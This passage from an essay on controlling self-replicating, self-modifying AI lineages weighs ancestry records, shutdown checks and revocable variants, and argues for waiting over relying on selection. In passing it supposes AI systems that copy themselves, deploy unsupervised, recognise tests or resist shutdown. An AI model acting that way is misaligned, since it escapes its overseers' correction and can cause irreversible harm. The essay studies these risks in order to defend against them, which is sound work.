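- whether it can create new instances of itself;
- whether changes to its memory, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or retraining itself;
- whether rewards, users, markets or survival favour some variants over others;
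- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and tools. Before release, they would have to show that it can't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, and that it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. They would also have to be able to revoke each variant.

This makes the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings much easier to apply, but some cases are still hard to classify. A personal assistant that saves lessons, rewrites its tools, learns from user ratings and has access to email would have four of the five properties, even if it could not copy itself. Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property would be too much.

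A system could also satisfy every rule about copying and still harm people. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) therefore proposes judging controls by a separate measure of human interests, since reproductive success shows only which lineages spread. Before release, developers could try to prove that any change their controls allow in the population would stay within safe limits. The proof would apply only if the real system met its assumptions, including those about what the descendants can change.

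### Waiting for understanding or relying on selection

Given these limits, one position is that developers should not build such systems until people can understand them. This case is strongest when a single failure would be irreversible. To keep the chance of catastrophe over a million uses below 1%, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 100 million per use. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent tests without a failure. No number of tests would be enough if the system might recognise them. Müller and colleagues add that what makes a system useful may also make it harder to control, so the systems people most want to build could be the hardest to test.

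A complete ban would also make these systems harder to understand. Thompson could not have investigated his circuit before evolving it, and the researchers who traced how a language model adds numbers needed a working model to study. Understanding is also a matter of degree. A rule requiring a full explanation would exclude every current language model, and a rule accepting a partial explanation would need to specify which parts must be explained.

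The opposite position is that humans can align AI by selection, as they did with dogs. Selection worked on dogs because breeders could see when a dog bit someone, the harm was limited, and they could stop breeding from that dog. Many AI products meet similar conditions. For example, if a scheduling program fails 300 times in a million uses and engineers notice and correct each failure, they can reasonably rely on selection and new tests.

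These conditions do not hold for a general intelligence that can recognise tests, copy itself or cause irreversible damage, so a good record under selection is not enough to justify releasing one. Developers would also need evidence from the system's internals that was not used to guide the search, or restrictions that would limit the damage if its values were wrong. Until they have either, the case for waiting is stronger. Meanwhile, they could improve their understanding by studying smaller or well-confined systems, without risking irreversible damage on the first test.
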